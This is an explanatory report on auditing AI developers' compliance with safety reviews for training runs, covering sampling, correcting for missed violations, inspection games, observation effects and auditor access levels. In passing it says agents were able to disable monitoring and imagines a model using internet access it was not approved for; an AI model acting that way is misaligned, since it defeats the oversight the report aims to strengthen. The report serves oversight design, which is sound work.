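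Sampling becomes reasonable if a rule covers small RL experiments and a developer has hundreds or thousands of them. Auditors could estimate the compliance rate for 1,000 runs to within five percentage points by randomly sampling about 280. They could check the documents for that many runs, but few could question the staff behind them all.

Sampling is more useful for checking the contents of a run. A long run can leave thousands of checkpoints and millions of records of what the model did. Suppose reviewers approved an RL run without internet access, but the model used the internet in 1% of its attempts. A random sample of 299 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. If the model used the internet only once in a million attempts, the same sample would have a 0.03% chance of including it. The auditor would do better to search all the network logs for that kind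 of breach, because one outside connection can be enough to cause an incident. Random samples work well for finding controls that fail often, such as a monitor that was off for a tenth of the run.

Records from the same run also tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information about the developer than their number suggests. If the auditor takes m records from each run, a standard approximation is

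effective number of records = total records ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how alike the records within a run are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Suppose ρ is 0.2. Ten records from each of 40 runs are worth about 143 independent ones, while 100 records from each of four runs are worth only 19. Both plans involve 400 records. The auditor should therefore take a few records from many runs, and look more deeply into a run only when something seems wrong.

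Travel can make this impractical. When a company has nine or more locations, such as substations, NERC has auditors choose eight and then sample equipment records within them. For physical visits, auditors use their judgement to choose at least four sites, or fewer with a documented reason. Data centres would present a similar problem.

### Dividing the runs by size and risk

A simple random sample can miss the runs that matter most. Suppose another developer has 400 covered runs, of which 20 are very large, 80 are RL runs that give the model tools or network access, and 300 are smaller and simpler. An auditor who picked 100 at random would get about five of the very large ones. If one of those had no review, the sample would miss it three times out of four.

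Stratified sampling avoids this. The auditor divides the runs into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The auditor can examine every large run, half of the riskier RL runs and a small share of the rest. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor multiplies the compliance rate in each stratum by the number of runs it contains:

| Stratum | Runs | Examined | Found compliant | Estimated compliant runs |
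|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| RL with tools or network access | 80 | 40 | 28 | 56 |
| Other | 300 | 40 | 38 | 285 |
| All | 400 | 100 | 84 | 359 |

An estimated 359 of the 400 runs complied, or 90%, with a margin of roughly five percentage points. The raw sample rate of 84 out of 100 is too low because the auditor deliberately oversampled the runs where violations were common. The rates for separate strata are also more informative than the total. A regulator would want to know that three in ten of the riskier RL runs failed, which the overall rate doesn't show.

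The auditor should define the strata before seeing any results, using facts that the developer can't easily change, such as the number of chips or whether the model had network access. If the strata depended on the developer's risk ratings, the developer could label a doubtful run as low-risk and reduce the chance that anyone would examine it.

Auditors will also want to follow up suspicious signs, such as a review that took ten minutes. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors select work for its importance, its novelty or signs that people had not reviewed it properly, but would keep some audits random so that the results can show trends. They think such warning signs become important for finding problems early when failure rates are low. Auditors have to keep the results of random and targeted audits separate. NERC warns that auditors can't extrapolate from a sample they chose by judgement.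 If an auditor picks ten suspicious runs and six are in violation, that is strong evidence of a problem, but the auditor can't infer from it how many of the other 30 runs are in violation.

### Who draws the sample

The auditor must draw the sample. The hypothetical developer has 28 runs with a prior, matching review, so if it could choose which 20 the auditor examined, it could take them all from those 28 and show a perfect record. A random sample of 20 from the 40 runs would miss all 12 flawed runs about once in 44,000 draws. The fuel regulations make the auditor responsible for selecting a simple random sample. In power-grid cybersecurity audits, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026), the company fills in detailed lists and the audit team chooses both the sample size and the items.

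A developer that can predict which runs will be sampled has nearly the same advantage as one that chooses them. Anyone with the same list, program and random seed will draw the same sample, so NERC's auditors choose a fresh seed and keep it confidential. For training runs, the auditor should draw the sample only after the developer has submitted the full register and sealed its records. The developer also needs protection against an auditor who picks runs to embarrass it. The auditor could send the developer a hash of the seed before receiving the register and reveal the seed after the draw, so that the developer could reproduce the sample.

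Companies often test samples of their own records, and an outside auditor may want to use that work. NERC allows this if the auditor first verifies that the company's sampling was unbiased, independent, complete, statistically sound and well documented. Even a perfectly drawn sample can't include a run that is missing from the register. The fuel rules address this problem for importers by having the auditor get a second list of shipments directly from the customs broker.

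### Correcting for violations that the check misses

The calculations so far assume that an auditor who examines a run always reaches the right answer. An auditor will almost always notice a missing review, but is much more likely to miss an internet connection that nobody recorded. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and derived a correction.

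The correction uses two properties of the check. Sensitivity is the chance that it flags a run that really is in violation, and specificity is the chance that it clears a run that really complies. Flagged runs are a mixture of real violations and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

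flagged share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and therefore

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an auditor's check catches half of all violations (sensitivity 0.5) and never raises a false alarm (specificity 1). If the check finds violations in 10% of runs, the estimated true share is 0.10 ÷ 0.5 = 20%. In a register of 40 runs, the four violations found imply about eight real ones, and the estimated compliance rate falls from 90% to 80%.

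Even rare false alarms change the estimate considerably. If the check wrongly flags 5% of compliant runs, the same 10% flagged share implies a true share of only 11%. If it wrongly flags 10%, all of the findings could be false alarms and the estimate is zero. At 15% the formula gives −14%, which is impossible. Such a result means the assumed sensitivity and specificity are incompatible with the flagged share (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). The formula also fails if the check flags compliant runs as often as violations, because the results then contain no information about the true share.

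An auditor also needs to sample more runs when the check misses some violations. With a 10% violation rate and a check that catches half, 5% of randomly chosen runs will lead to a finding. The auditor then needs 45 runs instead of 22 for a 90% chance of at least one finding. In the small register with four unreviewed runs, the detection probability for a sample of 17 would fall from 90% to 62%.

Examining every run doesn't remove this uncertainty. If an auditor checks all 40 runs, has a 50% chance of catching each violation and finds four, the 95% interval for the actual number of violations is four to 16, which means a compliance rate between 60% and 90%.

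The sensitivity of the check is also uncertain. To measure it, an auditor could have a separate team prepare records of 20 invented runs, each containing a violation, and mix these with the real ones. If the auditor catches ten, the estimated sensitivity is 50%, with an exact 95% interval of 27% to 73%. If the auditor then finds violations in 10% of the real runs, the true share would be between 14% and 37%, before allowing for sampling error in the 10%.

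A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study of the test had found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these reduced the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of this uncertainty came from the specificity, because the earlier study had included only 32 people without HIV. Many published intervals would look more precise than this. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common methods treat sensitivity and specificity as known, while Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for the uncertainty but performs poorly.

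Planted faults also have to resemble real ones. Edwards and colleagues stress that sensitivity measured in one setting must also hold in the setting where researchers apply it. A check that finds honest mistakes in invented records may miss a violation that a team has worked to hide.

Correcting for each kind of violation separately is safer. In the hypothetical developer's case, an auditor would find all four missing reviews and all four late ones from timestamps. Departures from the approved plan are harder to detect, and if the auditor caught only two of the four, the reported compliance rate would be 75% instead of 70%. Doubling only those two findings would give the correct total of 12 violations, whereas doubling all ten findings would give 20.

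### Using differences between inspectors

When inspectors can't plant faults, or nobody knows what real ones look like, missed violations can still be inferred from differences between inspectors. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed this method, called detection-controlled estimation. Suppose two inspectors get similar cases, and one finds violations in 16% of them while the other finds 8%. The second inspector must be missing at least half of the violations. If the first inspector catches every violation, the true rate is 16%, but if that inspector catches only 80% of violations, the true rate is 20%.

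In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) applied this reasoning to more than 1,000 inspections by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His models allowed for violations that inspectors missed and violations that continued from one inspection to the next. He used them to rank plants by their tendency to violate the rules, compare inspectors' detection rates, and study whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events.

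In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, Feinstein (1991) later estimated how much US income tax inspectors miss. He used detailed Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits of tax returns from 1982 and 1985. One equation related the amount of evasion to the taxpayer's income, tax rate, type of business and other characteristics. Another related the share detected to the examiner's identity and grade and to the complexity of the return. He then chose the values that made the actual audit results most likely. He could estimate individual detection rates for 43 examiners in each year, all of whom had audited at least 15 of the returns.

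The average examiner detected about half of the evasion. Feinstein estimated total evasion by multiplying the detected amount by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. The IRS had used a different method, in which examiners with extra information about taxpayers audited some returns a second time. For individuals who filed a return in 1982, Feinstein estimated $47.0 billion of evasion and the IRS $46.2 billion. The close agreement between the two methods is encouraging, though both relied on the same audit programme.

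The model estimated a slightly lower detection rate for overstated deductions than for hidden income, even though overstated deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to find. Feinstein called these estimates "somewhat troubling". When he assumed instead that examiners found every overstated deduction, the multiplier for 1985 rose from 1.96 to 2.77.

The data contain only detected violations, so a finding rate of 10% could mean that 20% of cases are in violation and inspectors catch half, or that 12.5% are and inspectors catch 80%. To separate the two, the model must include some factors that affect violations but not detection, and others that affect detection but not violations. It also requires correct assumptions about the mathematical form of each equation, and Feinstein acknowledged that the form he chose for evasion did not fit the data well. He also assumed that examiners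 never reported evasion where there was none. The overall detection rate depends in effect on how good the best examiners are, and his estimates of their detection rate ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the model. To settle this, he suggested giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases.

No AI developer has enough covered runs for the full method. Feinstein's 43 examiners had audited at least 645 returns in each year, while the hypothetical developer has 40 runs and might have three auditors. A simpler version has two auditors examine the same runs independently and applies capture-recapture to their findings. If one finds six violations and the other finds five, with three in common, the first auditor caught three of the second's five, which suggests a sensitivity of 60% and a total of about ten violations. As with lists of runs, the estimate is too low if both auditors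 miss the same things, for example by relying on the same falsified network log. The IRS approach of re-auditing some cases with better information is a stronger test. An auditor could copy it by choosing a few runs at random for recomputation and interviews.

### What a clean result means

An auditor who finds no violations in a sample can still put an upper limit on how many there might be. The limit is the largest number of violations that would still produce a clean sample more than 5% of the time. For the developer with 40 runs, this gives the following lowest plausible compliance rates at 95% confidence.

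| Runs examined, with no violation found | If the check catches every violation | If it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 57.5% (up to 17 violations) | 12.5% (up to 35) |
| 20 of 40 | 90% (up to 4) | 77.5% (up to 9) |
| 40 of 40 | 100% (none) | 90% (up to 4) |

Five clean runs would be compatible with 17 violations on the register if the check were perfect, and with almost any compliance rate if it caught only half of violations. If the total number of runs is very large and the check is perfect, the violation rate after sampling n clean runs is probably below 3 ÷ n, so 60 clean runs would put it below about 5%.

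If the auditor examined 20 of the 40 runs with a perfect check and found one violation, up to six of the 40 could be in violation, and the auditor could no longer claim that at least 90% comply. Sample sizes like those in the fuel rules assume that the auditor will find no errors. If the auditor finds one, they should examine more runs or report the wider range.

An auditor who examined 20 runs chosen at random from a register of 40 and found no violations could reasonably state, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of the registered runs had a valid review, assuming the check catches every violation. The auditor could not conclude that the developer complies with its policy or that the compliance rate is 100%. The statement also would not cover runs missing from the register or conduct outside the period examined, when staff may have behaved differently. If the auditor had chosen the 20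 runs by judgement, a clean result would support a conclusion about those 20 only.

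## How inspection changes behaviour

The results from a sample of runs apply to the rest only if the developer treats all runs alike. If staff know which runs an inspector will examine, they can take more care over those. The inspected runs will then have a higher compliance rate than the others, even if the inspector never makes a mistake.

Of the hypothetical developer's 40 covered runs, 28 had a prior, matching review. Suppose inspectors had told the developer in advance that they would examine ten particular runs, and nine of these complied. That leaves 19 compliant runs among the other 30, or 63%. The inspectors would truthfully report 90%, but the rate for the year is 70%. In general,

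overall rate = s × rate when watched + (1 − s) × rate when unwatched,

where s is the share of runs that inspectors watch. The difference between the two rates, about 27 percentage points here, is the observation effect. Choosing the ten runs at random doesn't remove it if the developer learns the choice before training starts. A larger sample of announced inspections would only measure the 90% more precisely.

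### The inspection game

Some of this behaviour is calculated, and game theorists have modelled it since they began analysing arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications from disarmament to accounting and environmental surveillance. In the basic model, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who would gain by breaking a rule.

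For a training run, let g be what the developer gains by skipping a review, which is mostly time. An inspector examines the run with probability p and, if there is a violation, finds it with probability d. The developer then pays a fine F. Skipping the review is worth g − p·d·F on average and complying is worth zero, so fines alone deter when

p·d·F ≥ g.

If g is $5 million, p is 0.25 and d is 0.8, the developer has a 20% chance of getting caught, and the fine F must be at least $25 million to deter it. A fine below $5 million would not deter the developer even if detection were certain.

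This version assumes that a developer keeps its gains even if it is caught. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses a version in which a violator gains only if it goes undetected. That would fit a rule requiring the developer to discard whatever the unreviewed run produced, and it would lower the necessary fine to $20 million.

The value of d is probably the least certain number here, because it falls when a team hides a violation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes from other industries that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, which takes unusually deep access and intensive testing to catch. If d were 0.2 for a concealed violation, the fine would have to be $100 million.

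Repeated audits raise the chance of detection if the evidence lasts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks eight of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the faults in them. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three. By the same reasoning, three yearly inspections that each had a 20% chance of exposing an unreviewed run would together have a 49% chance, and a fine of about $10 million would be enough to deter such a run. This calculation assumes that the inspections are independent, which they aren't if every inspector trusts the same falsified log.

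### Why some violations remain

The inspection rate is fixed in the deterrence condition, but inspectors also respond to what they expect developers to do. If every developer complied, inspections would find nothing, and a cost-conscious inspector would stop making them. Developers would then start skipping reviews, and inspections would become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to change.

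Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and the inspector keeps the fines. With F at $25 million and d at 0.8, inspecting a violator brings in $20 million on average, so inspections break even when one run in 20 is in violation. In equilibrium, the inspector therefore inspects 25% of runs and 5% of runs are in violation, or about two a year out of 40.

Raising the fine can lead the inspector to inspect less. If the fine doubles to $50 million, an inspection rate of 12.5% is enough to keep the developer indifferent between complying and violating. The violation rate falls to 2.5% if the inspector keeps the larger fines, but stays at 5% if the inspector's reward for finding a violation doesn't depend on the fine, as is likely for a public agency. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". It also cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties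 reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the penalties more strongly than it predicts. Higher fines therefore probably deter more than the model implies.

Avenhaus applies the same model to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In equilibrium the fines would have covered the cost, and the actual frequency of checks was close to the frequency calculated from the model. Avenhaus attributes the shortfall partly to the checks not being truly random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

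An inspector can do better than the equilibrium by publicly committing to an inspection rate and keeping to it, which is called inspector leadership. In the example, if the regulator promised to inspect 26% of runs, skipping a review would lose the developer money on average, so the developer would comply. The regulator would then have to keep paying for inspections that found nothing, which could be hard to defend when budgets are tight.

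### What the model leaves out

F can also include reputational and legal costs, since a developer that gets caught may lose customers or face lawsuits. If these costs came to $15 million, a fine of $10 million would make up the rest of the $25 million. Reputational costs only count if the finding becomes public.

Some engineers would refuse on grounds of conscience to start an unreviewed run, whatever the company stood to gain, and others might report it. If there were a 10% chance that someone reported the violation, independently of any inspection, the total chance of detection would rise from 20% to 28% and the necessary fine would fall to about $18 million.

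A team that forgets a review hasn't weighed g against anything, so the deterrence condition doesn't apply to it. A large fine might still persuade management to install software that blocks unreviewed runs. Avenhaus reports that including passengers who forget their monthly passes makes no significant difference to his results. But honest errors do affect a compliance rate, because they count as violations and some would remain at any level of fine.

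False alarms weaken deterrence because developers who comply can be fined too. If inspectors wrongly fined a compliant developer in 10% of inspections, a violation would raise the chance of a fine per inspection by only 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the fine F would have to rise from $25 million to $28.6 million to maintain deterrence.

The gain from skipping a review also changes over time. A three-week delay might cost $5 million in a quiet month and $50 million when a competitor is about to release a better model. With the same inspections, it would take a fine of $250 million to deter a violation at the higher figure. A regulator can't change its fines from month to month, but it can inspect more often when the gain from skipping a review is largest. Avenhaus notes that in arms control models, inspection effort should be highest where violations are most profitable, and that violations are also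 concentrated there.

### Hand washing with and without an observer

Hospitals have some of the clearest measurements of the observation effect, which medical researchers call the Hawthorne effect. The standard way to measure hand hygiene is to have a trained auditor watch on the ward. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) compared this method with an electronic location system that recorded hand hygiene on two organ transplant wards for eight months.

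Staff used hand-cleaning dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same moments and 1.07 for the visible dispensers in the previous week. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before auditors arrived, so it rose only once they were there. Use inside patients' rooms did not change significantly. These figures count dispenser uses, not the share of required hand cleanings that staff did, so they aren't compliance rates.

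*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* did measure compliance and found a similar pattern. Sensors in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo recorded 70.6% compliance when a human observer was present and 40.3% when none was. The sensors ran day and night, so differences between shifts may explain part of the gap.

Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that the effect of an audit on behaviour was temporary, weakened with distance from the auditor, and varied considerably with the time and place of the audit. A successful inspection in March may therefore be weak evidence of conduct in June.

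### Air pollution on days without monitoring

Hospital staff react to an observer they can see, whereas *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studies a response to a published monitoring schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particulate pollution only once every six days, and publishes the year's dates in advance. Counties that exceed the pollution limits face costly restrictions on industry and can lose federal highway money.

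Zou used satellite readings to compare air pollution on monitored days with that on the other five days of the six-day monitoring cycle. From 2001 to 2013, particulate pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The monitoring schedule is the most plausible cause, since very little else follows a six-day cycle. The gap did not appear near sites that measured every day, and it disappeared near 490 sites after they stopped monitoring.

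The average gap was small, but it was over 7% when a county's fine-particle pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. Local governments also seem to have contributed. They were 10% more likely to start a public air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on a day when the monitors were on.

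### How far a laboratory resembles these cases

Nobody appears to have measured the observation effect at an AI developer, and neither set of studies gives a number that would apply there. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a review, lists ease of compliance among the factors that influence the size of the effect. Cleaning one's hands takes seconds, but writing a safety case takes much longer, so a team without one can't produce it when an inspector arrives. The team could, however, switch on a monitor or close an internet connection within minutes. The hospital results are therefore a better guide to how inspection affects safeguards during a run than to how it affects reviews before the run.

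The pollution study is a closer match for the situation of an AI developer under competitive pressure, because it covers organisations that had a lot at stake and responded to a known schedule, mostly when they were close to breaking the limit. A developer could likewise follow its procedures for most of the year and cut corners before an important release. The 1.6% figure isn't comparable, because it measures air pollution from many sources. A developer controls its own training runs, so it could probably adjust its conduct far more precisely than a county can adjust its air quality.

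### Random timing

The EPA chose a regular schedule over random dates because a regular schedule is easy to administer. To make inspections less predictable, a regulator could hold a monthly draw that gave every active run a 25% chance of inspection, so staff would know the probability but not the dates.

A fixed number of visits a year is less effective, because the developer can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and an inspected party that can see each visit. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, but it can violate them freely after the last one. If three visits have to cover twelve months, and the penalty equals the gain from an undetected violation, the best probability of a visit in the first month is 22%. This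 schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already gone unnoticed.

If the regulator uses a separate random draw each month to decide whether to visit, the company never knows that a visit is the last. With one draw for the whole company and a 25% chance of a visit each month, the regulator would average three visits a year. In any year it would have a 3% chance of making no visits and a 5% chance of making six or more, so it would need some spare staff. It could also raise the probability before major releases, provided that the dates stayed random.

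More frequent checks also help. At US sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant, though he did find a significant gap at those far from any daily monitor. Measuring every day costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day.

### Unannounced visits

How much an announced inspection can reveal depends on what staff could change in the time available.

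| Notice | What staff could change before inspectors look |
|---|---|
| None | Settings that take minutes, such as alerts and network rules |
| 48 hours | Those settings throughout the run, and rehearsed answers to likely questions |
| Two weeks | All of this, plus a newly written review, though an outside timestamp would show its real date |

Even when a visit is unannounced, staff can warn their colleagues as soon as inspectors arrive. Inspectors should therefore copy the run's settings and recent logs before they interview anyone. The hospital trial reported in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* took similar precautions. Its observers had a cover story and limited each observation to 15 minutes, because earlier work had suggested that staff improved their behaviour after being watched for about that long.

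EU and French data protection authorities already carry out unannounced inspections, according to *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026). *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced unannounced inspections in 2006, and that Australia made short-notice assessment mandatory for its hospitals after a trial in 2017.

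*Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the best direct test of surprise inspections, a Danish trial that randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced accreditation visits and 11 to announced ones. The trial found no difference in how well the two groups met the standards. With only 23 hospitals, it could have missed a moderate effect. Notice may also make little difference to standards that take months to meet, and if the hospitals in the unannounced group knew that a visit would come at some point, they may have prepared just as thoroughly as the others. The trial is still a reason not to assume that surprise visits will find more problems.

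### Records collected now and sampled later

Software can automatically record most of what an inspector wants to know about a training run, including network connections, the status of monitors and the time of each approval. If it seals these records immediately, the inspector can wait until training has ended to choose which runs to examine. Every run then has the same chance of inspection when the team decides whether to follow the rules, so the developer cannot save its best conduct for the inspected runs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends random spot-audits of research records for a related reason, to make it harder to comply in appearance only, but warns that well-funded organisations may still produce convincing fakes.

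A continuous record is useful only if it has no gaps. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined whether local governments switched off their own pollution monitors on days when they had warned of bad air. They tested more than 1,300 US monitors and found clusters with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. An inspector of training runs could likewise check whether gaps in the logs coincide with risky experiments. AI agents as well as staff could cause such gaps, since OpenAI's own agents were able to disable monitoring.

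A developer should have to explain every gap in its logs, and an unexplained gap should count as a failure of the control being logged. Otherwise, a team would be safer switching off the log than recording a violation. Sampling the logs later can't prevent harm during the run, so it can't replace live alerts or occasional visits.

### Measuring the effect itself

A regulator that uses both announced and unannounced checks can estimate the observation effect if it randomly chooses which runs get notice. Suppose 20 of the hypothetical developer's runs get two weeks' notice and another 20 get none. If 18 of the runs with notice and 13 of those without comply with all the conditions of their approval, the estimated effect is 90% − 65% = 25 percentage points. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends from about zero to 50 points. Narrowing it to ten points either way would take roughly 120 runs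 in each group, more than any single developer in this position could supply.

Comparing each run with itself is more practical. Logs might show that the approved network restrictions were active for 98% of the hours when inspectors were on site and 80% of the hours in the month before. The 80% is the better estimate of normal conduct, and the 18-point difference shows the visit's effect. Medical researchers have used both approaches. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, compared open with covert observation. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* used existing patient records to compare the weeks of surprise visits at 1,984 American hospitals with the three weeks before and after. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* obtained a statistically significant result from Wi-Fi-connected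 dispensers with only ten observation periods over five weeks in one intensive care unit.

An estimate of zero could mean either that inspection deters violations all the time, which is the aim, or that staff falsified the logs used in the comparison. The regulator would need a second source of evidence, such as a cloud provider's network records, to tell which.

### What surprise inspections cost developers

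Inspectors rarely need to stop a training run during a surprise inspection, because copying a log or a saved checkpoint doesn't interrupt it. Developers would have reasonable objections to inspections that did stop a run. Stopping 20,000 chips for a day, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, would cost $960,000 in lost computing time. Ten such visits a year would cost nearly twice the $5 million that the developer in the example gained by skipping a review.

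Security is a more serious concern. A company that guards its model weights closely can't admit strangers at an hour's notice, and an intruder could pose as an inspector. The regulator could vet a small group of inspectors in advance and let the company confirm their identity by calling a known number. Inspectors could have access only to covered runs, not to unrelated research.

The people who approved a run may be travelling or asleep when inspectors arrive. Interviews could wait 48 hours if the inspectors secured the records at once. A developer might ask for the right to postpone visits during critical weeks, but that is when it has the most to gain from skipping a review. Allowing one short postponement a year, after inspectors have copied the records, would be a fairer compromise.

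A harder objection to answer is that people write less frankly when a stranger may read their words. Someone writing a dissent report on a planned run might soften a criticism if a regulator could pick that report at random. Confidentiality would help, as would a rule that inspectors can penalise a company for ignoring a strong objection but never for having received one. Some writers would probably still be more cautious, which would make the safety reviews slightly worse.

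## What access auditors and inspectors need

An inspector who arrives on a random day can still learn very little if the company chooses which records to show. A compliance rate also combines several facts, and verifying each one requires different records and different people.

| Part of the rate | Records and systems | People | What remains unverified without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register lists every run | Run register, chip inventories, records of how the company allocated its computing capacity, cloud and electricity bills | Staff who assign chips to teams | Whether the developer left runs out |
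| The rule covers the run | The policy in force at the time, planned and actual FLOP, the starting checkpoint, capability test results | Staff who decided whether the run needed a review | Whether the developer split or mislabelled runs to avoid a review |
| The review was on time | The full review, its outside timestamp, approval messages, the start time in the cluster's own logs | Everyone who could have refused approval | Whether the review came first, and whether anyone studied it |
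| The review matches the run | The approved configuration, and the code, data, grader, tools and network rules that the team actually used | Engineers who carried out the run | Whether reviewers approved this run or a safer version of it |
| The team met the conditions | The list of conditions, monitoring logs, alerts, test results from checkpoints | The person responsible for each condition | Whether the team ever put the promised safeguards in place |

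An auditor's access can change the reported rate even if the auditor makes no mistakes. If the hypothetical developer hands over only its safety reviews, the auditor will find one for 36 of the 40 registered runs and report 90%. If the developer also provides the start time of each run, the auditor will see that four reviews were late and report 80%. With the configurations and network logs as well, the auditor will find four more runs that departed from the approved plan and report 70%. If the developer also left ten runs off the register, the auditor could detect the omission only from the records of computing capacity.

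Interviews are useful throughout because staff know things that nobody wrote down. An engineer might explain that a run labelled as a test was really the start of a much larger one.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Each level adds to the access given at the level before. The last column of the table below applies the levels to a compliance rate for training runs.

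| Level | Duration | Access added | What an auditor could conclude about the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API (a remote connection for sending it requests), a few internal documents, signed statements by the company | Whether the company's documents for one model mention a review |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, compute allocation records, safety cases, decision records, interviews in several departments | The rate among registered runs, if the samples are representative and the company is honest |
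| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, decision or relevant employee, detailed compute accounting, major decisions as staff make them | The rate for all large runs, unless someone has compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspection of buildings, several independent audit teams | The rate including fairly small hidden runs, even if the company tries to deceive |

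In the paper's examples, auditors at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they could confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. They would need AAL-3 to state that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 therefore matters most for a compliance rate. Below AAL-3, auditors can check the numerator fairly well but largely have to trust the developer about the denominator. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, so even an audit at the recommended level could miss unlisted runs. Such an audit might still catch careless omissions if the auditor can compare compute allocation records with cloud bills.

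In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as already achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but both dates are uncertain and depend on significant early investment. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

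A company may refuse some of the access that a level requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors then draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, unless the company has an adequate reason. Suppose the hypothetical developer withholds the logs of six runs, the four that departed from the approved plan and two that complied. The auditor finds that 26 of the other 34 runs (76%) comply. If the auditor counts all six withheld runs as failures, the rate is 65% (26 of 40), below the true 70%, so the developer would do better to hand over the logs. Reporting the range from 65% to 80% would be more accurate but would give the developer less reason to cooperate.

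### Options for a compliance review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers a narrower kind of audit, in which an outside party checks whether a company follows its own framework. It leaves judging the framework's quality to other reviews.

Auditors can draw on four tiers of evidence. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports, approval emails and request tickets. Operational sources show what staff do day to day. They include interviews, internal messages and walkthroughs, in which a reviewer follows one piece of work from start to finish. Technical sources include system logs, monitoring tools and details of how the company develops its models.

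Homewood and colleagues also rate how confidential each source is. Approval emails and staff interviews are of medium sensitivity, while system logs and monitoring systems are highly sensitive. If the developer extracts the start times from its logs, an auditor could therefore check whether reviews were on time without seeing much of the most secret material. Checking that reviews match the runs is harder without highly sensitive records. A cautious developer could begin with the timing check, as long as it didn't present the result as a full compliance rate.

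The paper combines its options into three packages:

- In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads structural sources and the company announces that a review took place. The company decides when to hold one.
- The more ambitious version adds a firm that specialises in testing AI models, procedural sources and staff interviews. It takes place every 12 months, and the public learns the overall result.
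- The comprehensive version uses all four tiers and publishes a summary report. The company also delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

A minimalist review would probably find none of the hypothetical developer's 12 flawed runs, because organisation charts and board minutes rarely record when a particular run started. Approval emails and request tickets should reveal most of the eight missing or late reviews. Finding the four mismatches would probably require a comprehensive review. Homewood and colleagues don't specifically list chip inventories or records of computing use as sources, so even a comprehensive review could miss unlisted runs.

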